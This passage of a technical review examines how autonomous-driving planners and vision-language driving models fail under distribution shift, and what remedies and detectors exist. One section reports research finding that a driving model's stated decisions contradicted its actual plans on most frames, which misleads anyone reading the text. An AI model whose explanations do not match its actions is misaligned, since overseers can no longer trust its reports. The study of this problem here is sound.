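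Chembu and colleagues also asked the models to plan for altered scenes, such as one in which a green light had been red. No recording shows what a driver would have done in these scenes, so they used language models and rule-based checks to produce 1,000 reference paths. The checks removed paths that hit something or left the road, but a planner that chose a different safe path could still score poorly. The question labels are more reliable. People reviewed the automatic labels for every scene and made corrections in 46% of scenes, and a later check of 365 questions found errors in under 1%.

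Some developers train models to reason explicitly about alternatives, for example by asking whether an accident would have happened without the car that pulled out. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small vision-language models on accident videos, with and without this reasoning step. The models then chose whether to stop, slow down or maintain speed.

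The extra reasoning mostly made the models more cautious. In videos of normal driving, one model chose to stop or slow down in 61–69% of cases with the reasoning step, compared with 12–25% without it. This would look like an improvement in a test made up only of accidents.

Oh and Lee then hid parts of the videos. People changed their decisions mainly when the object that caused the accident was hidden. The same model changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden, and 52% when the mask covered only background. Because these rates are so similar, much of the change may be a reaction to the mask itself. Even with the reasoning step, the model hadn't learned to base its decision on the cause.

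Models trained with this kind of reasoning also planned more cautious paths. In recordings where the driver moved at least half a metre sideways, they planned such a move in 6% of cases, compared with 19% for models trained without it. They could still get a lower average error because most nuScenes driving is straight.

### Training the words and the plan to agree

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) found that in closed-loop driving, the speed decision stated by a VLA called MindDrive differed from its planned path on 83.5% of frames, so someone reading the text to predict the car's next move would usually have been misled. In one run, the text described keeping to a slow or moderate speed while the plan accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian. On recorded scenes where the human driver's choice was known, the text was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and the path in 13%.

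Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on several versions of each scene, pairing every safe decision with a path that carried it out. The contradictions fell to 1.8% of frames. When they forced a different decision on the model, the plan followed it at least 99% of the time, so the decision now controlled the plan. But the driving score rose only from 73.2 to 78.5. The car's motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames, partly because the model kept replacing its plan before the car had carried it out.

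Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes to see whether better driving comes with better rationales. The paths often improved even where the rationale stayed the same or got worse, so at least some of the improvement didn't come from better rationales.

They then trained a second model to check five links: from the scene to its description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the chosen manoeuvre, from the justification to the path, and from the manoeuvre to the path. A rationale passes only if all five links are consistent. Foutter and colleagues point out that passing is necessary but not sufficient, because a model could write a consistent account and still compute its path some other way.

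Using these checks as a reward appeared to change the planner's behaviour as well as its wording. On images edited to add or remove rare hazards, such as a tree across the lane, the retrained planner responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model. This is the most direct evidence so far that better-grounded rationales can help in unusual scenes, though it comes from synthetic images.

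## Tests in unseen cities, roads and traffic

Deleting cars, blanking cameras and inserting obstacles all create artificial scenes, so a model may fail simply because the scene looks odd. Another approach uses real recordings and keeps some kinds of scene out of the training set.

### Two ways to leave something out

Some tests train a model in one place and evaluate it in another. This is close to what a company faces when it enters a new city, but many things change at once. In Singapore, traffic drives on the opposite side of the road from Boston, lanes tend to be narrower, and the buildings and drivers' habits are different. If the error rises, researchers can't tell from the result which of these changes caused it. Comparing two separate datasets adds differences in sensors and mapping.

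The other design re-splits a single dataset so that the test set contains a kind of scene missing from the training set. The sensors, file format and labelling stay the same, and the experimenter chooses which property to vary. However, the withheld scenes often differ in difficulty too. A crowded junction is harder to forecast than an empty road, even for a model that has trained on thousands of crowded junctions.

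In both designs, researchers can train a second model on the withheld kind of scene to estimate how much of the added error comes from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity. Suppose a model's error is 2 metres in the city where it was trained and 3 metres in a new city. If a model trained in the new city has an error of 2.8 metres there, 0.8 metres of the increase comes from the new city being harder and 0.2 metres from its being unfamiliar.

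Two older benchmarks established these tests in driving research. CARNOVEL (2020) tests planners in the CARLA simulator on road layouts that were missing from their training, such as roundabouts. In the Shifts dataset (2021), from the Russian company Yandex, models learn to predict traffic from dry-weather recordings in Moscow and are then tested in other cities and in rain and snow.

### One dataset split three ways

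*ControlledShifts* re-splits about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For each of three properties, it withholds about 15% of the scenes for testing and uses the rest for training.

The background-agents split uses the human labels from *Causal Agents* to count the irrelevant road users in each scene, and withholds the scenes with the most. According to the paper's method section, the test uses copies of these scenes with the irrelevant road users deleted, although an appendix describes the test scenes as densely populated. The safety split scores each scene by how much danger nearby road users pose to the ego vehicle, and withholds the highest-scoring scenes. The road-layout split turns each map into a network of connected lanes, sorts the networks into ten groups by shape, and withholds the groups that differ most from the rest. These were mainly long, straight roads with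 few crossings, so the models were trained on complicated layouts and tested on simpler ones.

The researchers trained four prediction models with 1.5 million to 27 million parameters. They also trained a simple reference model that receives only the ego vehicle's past motion, without information about the map or other road users.

The error in the table is the distance between the true final position and the nearest of six predicted end points, plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigned to the path to that end point. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. Each figure is the change from familiar scenes to withheld ones.

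| Model | Background agents: error | Road layout: error | Safety: error | Safety: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | +22% | +29% | +17% | +45% |
| SceneTransformer | +23% | +17% | +8% | +21% |
| Wayformer | +20% | +8% | +10% | +27% |
| MTR | +21% | +7% | +9% | +28% |
| Simple reference model | +11% | −4% | +3% | +8% |

When the experimenters split the scenes at random instead, the four models' errors changed by less than 1%.

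On the background-agents split, the four models did 20–23% worse, but the simple model also did 11% worse. The simple model receives no information about other road users, so their number or deletion can't directly affect its forecasts. The ego vehicle's motion must have been harder to extrapolate in these scenes. This also accounts for part of the other four models' drop in performance, so that part isn't evidence of a shortcut.

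Subtracting 11% from 20% doesn't give the size of the remaining part, because the two models started from very different errors. The simple model's error rose from 12.0 to 13.4 metres, while Wayformer's rose from 2.9 to 3.5 metres. If irrelevant road users were deleted from the test scenes, the remaining part also reflects both reliance on those road users and a reaction to unusually empty streets, as in the original deletion test.

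The road-layout split gives better evidence that unfamiliar scenes are a problem. The simple model did slightly better on the withheld roads, as expected where cars mostly drive straight. The four models that also used the map and other road users did 7–29% worse. Harder scenes don't explain this drop well, so the unfamiliar layout probably caused it.

The average rise in distance error was smallest on the safety split of the three, but the collision rate there rose by 21–45%. Dangerous scenes produce more near-contacts for any model, and the simple model's 8% rise is a rough estimate of that effect.

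A model can perform poorly even if its performance drops little under distribution shift. *ControlledShifts* scores each model's "stability" by comparing its errors on each split with its errors under the random split. Averaged over the three splits, the simple model is the most stable of the five, because its accuracy was already low under the random split. AutoBot had the largest rise in collision rate on the safety split, but its rate there was 3.2%, less than half of Wayformer's 6.6%.

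The experimenters trained each model only once per split and attribute all the differences in results to the splits. The simple model's results cast doubt on this. Its error was about 11 metres under the random split but only about 8 metres on both the familiar and the withheld scenes of the road-layout split. Together, those two groups cover the same range of scenes as the random split, so much of the 3-metre difference may come from chance in training. This affects the table less, because each figure compares the same trained model on two sets of scenes, but a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little without repeated training runs.

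### Between Boston and Singapore

The usual split of nuScenes can't measure transfer between its two cities because both appear in the training set and the test set. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore put all the Singapore scenes in the training set and all the Boston scenes in the test set. It also generated synthetic training images that kept the recorded road layout and traffic but changed the appearance of the surroundings. UniAD's L2 error in Boston was 0.98 metres when it was trained with images styled after Boston, and 1.17 metres when the images were styled after Singapore. Since the layouts were the same, the difference suggests that appearance accounts for part of the transfer problem, although L2 error is a weak measure of driving, as the tests with blank images showed.

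In *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025), L2 error and collision rate rose substantially when end-to-end planners were tested in a new city without retraining.

Closed-loop tests show the effect on driving more directly. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used behaviour cloning to train one policy on recordings from Boston and another on recordings from Singapore. Each policy learned from 3,200 nine-second recordings, or eight hours of driving. The policies receive only road geometry and the positions of nearby vehicles, so differences in how buildings look can't affect them. In the simulator, the policy under test controls every moving vehicle. A vehicle succeeds if it gets within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds.

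| Where the policy trained | Success in Boston | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% |
| Singapore | 36.7% | 55.5% |

Unlike the nuScenes comparison of image styles, this experiment controls for how hard each city is. Policies trained and tested in the same city do about equally well in each one, so the gaps of 13 and 19 percentage points come from training in a different city from the test city.

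In one Boston scene, the Singapore-trained policy kept to the left, as it had learned to do. A vehicle drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four vehicles had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal.

In Singapore, "keep left" and "follow the direction of your lane" nearly always lead to the same action. As with the zebra-crossing rule, the recordings therefore don't determine which rule the policy learns.

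Wang and colleagues also tested how much the side of the road matters. When they mirrored the Boston map so that traffic kept left, the Singapore-trained policy's success rate rose only from 36.7% to 38.2%. Mirroring the Singapore map raised the Boston-trained policy's rate from 42.3% to 44.0%. Despite the head-on crash, driving side seems to explain less than 2 points of either gap. The Boston-trained policy left the road in 36% of its runs in Singapore and collided in only 4%. In one example, two vehicles drifted off a road whose lanes were narrower than those the policy was trained on.

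Both policies also failed in about 44% of runs in the city where they had trained. Eight hours of recordings is very little training data, and a planner trained on a large fleet's data might lose less performance in a new city, or lose it in different ways. The experiment shows that policies trained by imitation can transfer badly, but it doesn't measure how badly a commercial planner would transfer.

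### A policy that learned without human drivers

A policy from Applied Intuition, a simulation software company, handled left-hand traffic without this problem. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains policies by *self-play*, in which they drive in simulation among copies of themselves. Training starts from random weights and uses no examples of human driving. Only the maps come from recorded data. The simulator adds scripted traffic, and between episodes it varies the vehicles' sizes and handling, the traffic density and the reward weights.

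Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different collections of maps and tested each, without further training, on the maps used to train the others. In Singapore, a policy trained only on US cities scored 0.747 for realism, one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748, and one trained on Waymo's US maps scored 0.753. They therefore found no clear penalty for never having seen left-hand traffic, though each score comes from only about 100 scenes and a small penalty could have been missed. A policy trained on five fictional towns from the CARLA simulator averaged 0.720 over all the test locations, compared with 0.731 for the best policy.

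Realism is also a rather insensitive measure. It compares the simulated vehicles' speeds, distances from other vehicles and distances from the road edge with those of human drivers. In Singapore, Wang and colleagues' Boston-trained imitation policy scored 0.680 on a similar measure and the local policy scored 0.701, but the Boston-trained policy failed in 58% of runs and the local one in 45%.

TerraZero's safety score is better evidence about which side of the road the policies drove on. It is the lowest of four marks: avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, keeping a safe time gap and driving in the correct direction. A policy that kept right in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, should do badly on direction. The five policies averaged 0.833 there, one of the highest results for any location. The other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, so the test doesn't show how the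 policies would handle Singapore drivers who react to them.

Wu and colleagues describe the left-hand driving as emergent, but every piece of road in the policy's input comes with a direction, and training penalises a vehicle for pointing away from the direction of its lane. A policy that follows those directions will keep left in Singapore without having learned anything about left-hand traffic.

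The planner's inputs also affect what kind of shift the move to Singapore is. For a planner whose input shows only the road, the move changes P(y|x), as the move from Paris to London does. If the input x includes the direction of each lane, following the lane is right in both countries, and only P(x) changes. A developer can therefore make some shifts easier to handle by choosing better inputs, provided the map is correct.

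The policies in the two studies differed in their inputs, their rewards, and the number and variety of their maps, so the results don't establish that imitation teaches shortcuts and self-play doesn't. Wang and colleagues also used self-play, with rewards only for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. When they gave the Boston-trained imitator further training by self-play in Boston, it did better in Singapore but remained far behind a policy that had practised on Singapore's map and succeeded in 87–94% of runs.

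That result doesn't rule out imitation as the problem either, because self-play started from the imitation-trained policy and was penalized for moving far from it. Neither study made a fair comparison, which would train the same network on the same inputs and maps in one country, once by imitation and once by self-play from scratch, and test both in another country.

The contrast shows that a policy can transfer well to an unfamiliar country without any recordings of drivers there. It isn't evidence about driving from camera images, since TerraZero's policies receive exact positions and lane geometry. Imitation can still help make driving more humanlike. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy in Singapore by self-play alone, nearly all its vehicles reached their goals, but they moved less like human-driven cars than those of the policy first trained by imitation.

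### Predicting which places will be difficult

Testing every pair of cities takes a lot of work, so a developer might want to estimate in advance how well a model will transfer. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tried this for prediction models in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, using 24 datasets of moving vehicles and pedestrians.

They first trained a network on all 24 datasets to compress each scene into 32 numbers. They then summarised each dataset by the average and spread of those numbers, and measured how well one dataset could stand in for another with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With a single number per scene and bell-shaped distributions, the formula is

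D(E‖T) = ln(σ_T/σ_E) + (σ_E² + (μ_E − μ_T)²) / (2σ_T²) − ½

E is the test dataset and T is the training dataset. μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. D is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as the test data falls further outside what the training data covers.

Suppose the single number is speed, which averages 40 km/h with a spread of 15 in city A and 30 km/h with a spread of 5 in city B. Training in A and testing in B gives D = 0.88, while the reverse gives D = 4.90. Transfer also depends on direction, because a model trained on A's wide range of speeds has usually seen B's speeds too.

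The divergence between real datasets can be far more asymmetric. It was 358 with Waymo's data for training and nuScenes for testing, and 36,602 with the two swapped. This fits earlier findings that models trained on Waymo's data do better on nuScenes than models trained on nuScenes do on Waymo's data.

Westny and colleagues then trained a prediction model called QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, giving 552 pairs. The rank correlation between divergence and minADE was 0.81, so pairs with higher divergence generally had larger prediction errors. The correlation was below 0.5 for three distance measures that ignore direction.

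Much of the high correlation may come from obvious differences between the 24 datasets, which include German motorways, roundabouts filmed by drones and pedestrians on pavements. Developers would already know that a model trained on pedestrians will do badly on motorways. Ranking two similar cities is harder, and the overall correlation could be high even if the measure were poor at it. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that the method can tell a safe new city from a dangerous one.

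Differences in difficulty also affect this test. Fast traffic produces larger errors in metres for any model, and the ratio of the two datasets' average speeds alone gives a correlation of 0.62. Subtracting the error of a model trained on the test dataset would come closer to measuring transfer.

The measure also needs recordings from the destination, so it can't assess a city where nobody has recorded yet. It is useful for choosing which existing data to train on, or for checking whether a first batch of recordings from a new city resembles the existing data. Scenes missing from that batch won't affect the result.

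### Shifts that nobody thought to test

InterPlan, a closed-loop benchmark, takes recorded scenes and adds hazards such as roadworks, crash sites and pedestrians crossing where drivers don't expect them. PDM-Closed, a planner built on hand-written rules, scores 92 out of 100 on ordinary scenes from the same dataset but 42 on InterPlan.

TerraZero's planner scores 94 and 71 on the two tests, the highest on each among the planners that Wu and colleagues compare. But their simulator fills its training scenes with traffic cones, crashed cars and pedestrians who step out away from crossings, and they acknowledge that InterPlan's hazards resemble these scenes. Training for known hazards is sensible and probably improves the planner, but the InterPlan score of 71 therefore measures how well it handles hazards its developers anticipated, not how well it handles unexpected ones.

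Every held-out test can withhold only the properties that its designers have identified. *ControlledShifts* varies three properties and acknowledges that these don't cover all the shifts a vehicle may meet. Weather and time of day would have been hard to add because datasets of recorded motion generally leave them out.

Withholding a whole city takes less foresight, since it introduces differences nobody listed. But the test exposes a shortcut only if following the misleading cue gives the wrong answer in that city. The planner that treats parked vans as a cue to pull out would pass in any city where vans stop mainly on one-way streets. Passing in ten such cities would be no further evidence that it checks the opposite lane, however much their buildings, weather and road layouts differed.

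## Experiments with remedies: training changes and detectors of unfamiliar scenes

Since tests can miss shortcuts, developers have tried changing training to make planners less likely to learn them. They have also built detectors that warn the vehicle when a scene is unlike the training data.

### Hiding the car's recent motion

The copycat problem arises when a planner can work out the car's recent motion, so an obvious remedy is to hide that motion for part of the training. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) used this technique, called *dropout*, to erase the car's past positions from a random half of the training examples, leaving only the current one.

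Suppose a recording shows a driver slowing for a stop sign. When a training example omits the car's past positions, the planner can't match the driver by continuing the slowdown, so it can reduce its error only by using other cues, such as the sign. After training, the planner receives past positions again, but it should also have learned the cue it needs to start braking.

With dropout alone, the planner handled stop signs, red lights and lane following in simulation. But in 20 runs with a car parked at the roadside, it hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 runs that started away from the lane centre, it never recovered. Dropout had removed an easy way to imitate, but the planner still had few examples of steering around obstacles or back into its lane.

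Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, compared several sets of inputs on nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of driving with its own simulator, which scores planners from 0 to 100. They also built a planner, PlanTF, that uses dropout to hide speed, acceleration and steering angle at random and independently during training, but never position or heading. If each of the three had a 50% chance of being hidden, one training example in eight would include none of them.

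| Information about the ego vehicle | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| Also speed, acceleration and steering | 88.6 | 83.2 | 74.8 |
| The same, with dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

The planner that received past motion as an input did best in the open-loop test but far worse than the others when it had to drive. Even without past motion, a planner could use the current steering angle as a shortcut. In one left turn, changing the steering angle input from about 9 to 29 degrees sent the planned path off the road. Dropout made the planner less sensitive to such changes.

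The size of the gain is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues give two reactive-traffic scores, 74.8 and 77.5, for what appears to be the same planner without dropout. The improvement is somewhere between 3 and 6 points. PlanTF scored only 61.7 with reactive traffic on scenes chosen because a rule-based planner did badly in them.

A later method, *CAR Planner*, keeps all the inputs but penalises the network for concentrating on a few of the six numbers that describe the ego vehicle's state. On the difficult nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, it scored 66.1, compared with 59.8 for a retrained PlanTF. When its developers removed one of the six numbers, PlanTF's score on ordinary scenes fell from 79.4 to 72.7, while CAR Planner's fell from 78.3 to 78.0. They interpret a smaller drop as less reliance on shortcuts, but the score of a planner with no remedy fell only from 74.5 to 73.7, so the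 drop is a poor measure of that reliance. The penalty also doesn't prevent a planner from using all six numbers equally while ignoring the road.

### Keeping ego status apart from the scene

Tang and colleagues, who blamed the early mixing of ego status into image features, designed a planner called AdaptiveAD that processes the scene in two branches. One branch builds its view of the road without ego status and proposes a plan. The other uses ego status and proposes its own. A final module combines the two plans, weighting each according to the scene.

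On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had an L2 error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for VAD, the planner it builds on. With the speed reading set to zero, the error rose to 4.08 metres for AdaptiveAD and 5.54 for VAD. Some of that rise is legitimate, as in the earlier false-speed tests, but a reading of 100 metres per second plainly contradicts the images. With that reading, the error was 5.06 metres for AdaptiveAD and 14.93 for VAD.

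The separation isn't complete. Without ego status, moving objects can blur in the first branch's view, so Tang and colleagues train that branch to resemble the second one, which could bring ego status back in. They argue that this leak is negligible because the training focuses on the areas around other road users and the information could reach the plan only indirectly. The final module can also give more weight to the ego-status branch. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD completed 19% of routes successfully, only slightly more than VAD's 17%.

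### Changing what training rewards

Withholding recent motion may achieve little if the planner can recover it from two consecutive camera frames. Another option is to penalise the network for retaining it. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite a method of this kind by Seo and colleagues, called Past Action Leakage Regularization. In simplified form, such training minimises

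imitation error + λ × leakage

where leakage measures how much the network's internal representation reveals about the driver's past actions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is too small, the planner keeps copying. If it is too large, the network may lose information it needs, because the right action now often resembles the last one. The penalty also does nothing about shortcuts unrelated to past actions, such as using a parked van as a cue to pull out.

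ChauffeurNet's developers added penalties for overlapping other road users and for leaving the road. They also switched off the imitation part of the objective in a random half of the examples. With these changes and some artificial training examples, the planner hit the parked car in about 10% of runs instead of half. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because in a few runs the car started too fast to steer around it in time. But the changes also sometimes made the planner too aggressive when trying to pass a slow car, so that it grazed the edge of the road.

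*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* goes further and uses the output of perception as the main training signal. Training compares the plan with detected lane centre lines and the predicted motion of other road users, and relies less on the path the human driver took. The planner did much better than AdaptiveAD on Bench2Drive, with a score of 78.1, but it still completed only 48.6% of routes. If perception misses a cyclist during training, the planner learns from a scene without the cyclist.

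### Subtracting the influence of context

*CausalVAD*, a later method from Tang and colleagues, keeps VAD's training objective but changes what information reaches the planner. The clusters that stand in for contexts come from a trained VAD, with 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the motion of road users. Tang and colleagues then train a new network that estimates how much of each representation these contexts could explain and removes part of it:

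S_clean = S_in − G × C

S_in is the original representation, C is the part that the contexts explain, and G is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much to subtract. The subtraction is valid only if the useful and misleading parts simply add together. Tang and colleagues describe the method as approximating the adjustment formula, not as proving that it has isolated the causes.

Compared with a small version of VAD, CausalVAD reduced L2 error on nuScenes from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. In turns, which are less common in the data, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. But with the speed reading set to zero, CausalVAD's error was still 4.80 metres, compared with 6.94 for the small VAD. On Bench2Drive, CausalVAD completed 19% of routes.

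Tang and colleagues also added noise to the planner's internal representation of other road users. At the highest noise level, the small VAD's collision rate rose from 0.44% to 1.87%, while CausalVAD's rose from 0.11% to 0.38%. They interpret this smaller increase as evidence that the method has cut misleading links. It could also mean that CausalVAD relies less on information about other road users, since the noise would not affect a planner that didn't use that information at all. Deleting relevant and irrelevant road users separately would distinguish between the two explanations.

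The numbers of clusters come from nuScenes categories, such as the dataset's 10 object types, which are unrelated to whether a street is one-way.

### Practising towards different goals

In a recording, the car's first second of motion often reveals where it will go. To break this link, Zhou and colleagues took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's data and used the map to generate other destinations the car could reach by changing lane, turning or going straight. The resulting benchmark has 9,096 tests. Many start from the same second of driving but have different goals, so a planner that only continues its past motion can't reach all of them.

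Researchers used MTR, a prediction model trained by imitation, as a planner by following whichever of its predicted paths ended nearest the goal. They then combined MTR's internal features with reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress and reaching the goal and penalised collisions, leaving the road and abrupt movements. Like reinforcement learning, DAgger lets a planner learn from its own mistakes, but it needs an expert to say what the planner should have done.

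| Outcome | Imitation | Imitation and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 30.8% | 49.6% | 4.1% |
| Collided | 15.6% | 22.3% | 32.8% |
| Left the road | 8.9% | 26.8% | 56.3% |
| Got stuck | 44.7% | 1.3% | 6.8% |

The combined planner reached far more goals and almost never got stuck, but the share of runs that ended in a collision or off the road roughly doubled, from about 25% to 49%. A stuck car can be a hazard, but it is usually safer than one that leaves the road, so the remedy made this planner less safe.

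Heavier penalties didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by five, the off-road rate fell from 26.8% to 23.9%, but the collision rate rose from 23.0% to 27.3%.

The simulator caused some of the collisions. On the original scenes, a car that exactly repeated the human driver's path collided in 17.6% of runs, because the other vehicles followed simple rules and didn't always behave as the real ones had. This affects all the planners in the table, so it doesn't explain why the combined one did worse. The poor result for reinforcement learning alone suggests that the training was too short or too simple to show what the approach can do. The self-play policies that drove well in unfamiliar cities show that practice in simulation can work much better.

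### Adding recordings and artificial examples

More recordings help most with situations that are already fairly common. Suppose a dataset contains 10 million scenes, of which 100 are of a particular dangerous kind. Reducing the planner's error by 5 metres in each of those 100 lowers the average error by only 0.05 millimetres. Reducing it by 1 millimetre in all the ordinary scenes lowers the average about 20 times as much. Collecting ten times as much data gives the planner 1,000 dangerous scenes to learn from, but they still make up the same share of the average.

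The extra examples can still help, because a large enough network can learn the dangerous scenes without getting worse at the others. A developer can give the dangerous scenes more weight, but someone has to find them first. More data also brought diminishing returns in Roelofs and colleagues' deletion tests of prediction models.

Artificial training examples can supply situations that are missing from recorded human driving. ChauffeurNet's developers took recorded paths, shifted the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original one. Before training on these examples, the planner had never recovered from a bad starting position. Afterwards, it recovered in half of the test runs, and all of those recoveries were at lower speeds.

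Cheng and colleagues found that artificial examples of recovery help only some planners. The examples raised the closed-loop score from 71.9 to 86.0 for the planner given only position and heading, and from 77.3 to 86.5 for the planner with dropout. The planner given past motion scored about 65 with or without them, probably because it was still extrapolating. The remedies evidently depend on each other, because without the artificial examples, the planner with dropout did no better than a similar planner without dropout.

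Developers can also alter a scene so that the right action changes. According to *CarPLAN* (2026), PLUTO's developers removed the vehicle ahead or inverted the traffic light. Their *contrastive* training pushes the network's representations of the original and altered scenes apart, so the network can't treat a red light and a green one as equivalent. In CAR Planner's comparison, PLUTO scored 56.7 on the difficult scenes with reactive traffic, slightly above the 53.1 for the planner with no remedy. The two planners also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrastive training. The method also covers only the cues its developers thought to alter.

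### Estimating that a scene is unfamiliar

None of these remedies removes every failure, so a vehicle might also need to recognise when its planner is unreliable. One way is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Training on the same data makes the outputs similar in familiar scenes but does not ensure this in unfamiliar ones. Suppose five models forecast how far the cyclist at our junction will have moved out after three seconds. Forecasts of 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6 metres suggest that the scene is familiar, while forecasts of 0, 0.4, 1.5, 2.6 and 3.0 metres suggest that it is unfamiliar and that the forecasts are unreliable.

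De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, propose a detector that needs only one prediction model. It splits the last five seconds of a road user's observed motion in half. The model's existing encoder processes the first half, and an added network forecasts the second half. Because the second half has already happened, the vehicle can check the forecast at once instead of waiting to see what the road user does next. The detector's score is

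S = ‖∇_h L‖

L is the error of this forecast (measured by how low a probability the network assigned to the true path), and h is the internal representation just before the network's final layer. ∇_h L describes how L changes as h changes, and the bars denote its size. When the score is large, a small change in the representation would change the error a lot, which tends to happen when the representation fits the scene badly.

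De Vita and colleagues tested the detector on the new cities and bad weather in the Shifts dataset. They report *AUROC*, the same measure as the AUC used to score the obstacle classifier. Here, AUROC is the chance that the detector gives an unfamiliar scene a higher score than a familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| Two methods using five models | 50.9% and 52.1% |
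| Best earlier method | 56.8% |
| Size of the error L alone | 51.0% |
| Gradient-based score S | 71.0% |

The gradient-based score is a clear improvement, but it still ranks 29 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. It was also less dependable on a second dataset, Argoverse. De Vita and colleagues removed all left turns, all right turns or all fast driving from the training data and then tried to detect the missing kind of driving. The AUROC was 70–79%, but the unfamiliar scenes often had lower scores than the familiar ones. They suspect that the prediction models had not trained properly after losing so much data. Anyone using a detector on the road has to know in advance whether a high or a low score signals an unfamiliar scene.

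The results were much better in a simple driving simulator, where the detector had to predict collisions one second ahead. AUROC was 96% at junctions and roundabouts and 99.9% in merges, and each check took only 3–4 milliseconds. But a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in one second, about the distance it needs to stop if it brakes hard immediately. Half of the test runs ended in a collision, a far higher proportion than on real roads.

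### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of dangerous scenes while raising a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. In 10 million scenes, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 99,999 false alarms in the 9,999,900 safe scenes. The chance that a given alarm is real is

95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 1 in 1,050

If each scene lasts ten seconds, the vehicle gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes and meets a dangerous scene about every 280 hours.

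| False alarms in safe scenes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 2 |

Catching the last 5% of dangerous scenes would barely change these shares. Only a much lower false-alarm rate would.

This hypothetical detector is far better than the one tested on Shifts, since a 95% detection rate with a 1% false alarm rate implies an AUROC of at least 94%. Unfamiliar scenes are also much more common than dangerous ones. A detector that correctly flags every snowy street gets a perfect score on Shifts, but most drives down snowy streets end without incident. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out brief errors, but it wouldn't help if the detector flagged the snow for the whole journey.

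### What the vehicle should do on an alarm

The right response depends on its cost as well as on the chance that the alarm is real. If p is that chance, H is the harm that a response prevents in a dangerous scene, and C is the harm it causes in a safe one, responding is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With p at 1 in 1,050, responding is worthwhile only if an unnecessary response does less than about a thousandth of the harm that a justified one prevents. Easing off the accelerator and leaving a larger gap could meet that condition. At our junction, the car might slow from 23 to 15 km/h and stay behind the cyclist until the road is clear. An emergency stop on a motorway probably wouldn't meet it, because a thousand unnecessary stops could cause more crashes than the one justified stop prevents.

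A vehicle could therefore start with a mild response and respond more strongly only if other evidence supports the alarm, such as a lidar return from an object in the planned path. Asking a remote operator for help suits a stationary or slow car, but a person usually can't understand the scene in the one second before a collision. Handing control to a driver has the same problem.

Switching to a second planner helps only if that planner is better in the scene that caused the alarm. A planner trained on the same recordings may have learned the same shortcut. A simple rule that checks the path for obstacles is less likely to rely on that shortcut, but it still needs perception to find the obstacle. The correction that made Alpamayo stop in time would also depend on perception.

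### Adapting the model on the road

The vehicle could adjust its model to the new conditions instead of raising an alarm. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this for several end-to-end planners without labelled data. The method changes only about one in 10,000 of a network's parameters, mainly to rescale its internal signals.

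The method changes the model's parameters to reduce the uncertainty of its perception outputs. It then compares the car's actual position with the position the model would have predicted from the previous frame. If the change does not bring the two closer, the method restores the old parameters.

With severe noise added to the nuScenes images, UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation brought it down to 0.72%. Across six planners, adaptation removed on average 30% of the increase in collisions and 36% of the increase in L2 error. The L2 average falls to 25% without one planner, for which noise had increased the error by only 2 centimetres and adaptation removed almost all of that increase. On NAVSIM, where the method could make only one adjustment per scene, seven planners recovered 9% of their lost score on average.

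The comparison with the car's actual position is less useful on the road than these tests suggest. In nuScenes, a human drove the car, so the comparison gives the model information about good driving. On the road, the car mostly goes where the planner sends it. If the planner steers towards the parked van and the car follows, the predicted and actual positions match. Fang and colleagues describe a closed-loop test in which UniAD, given corrupted images, collided without adaptation and finished the route with it, but this is only one example.

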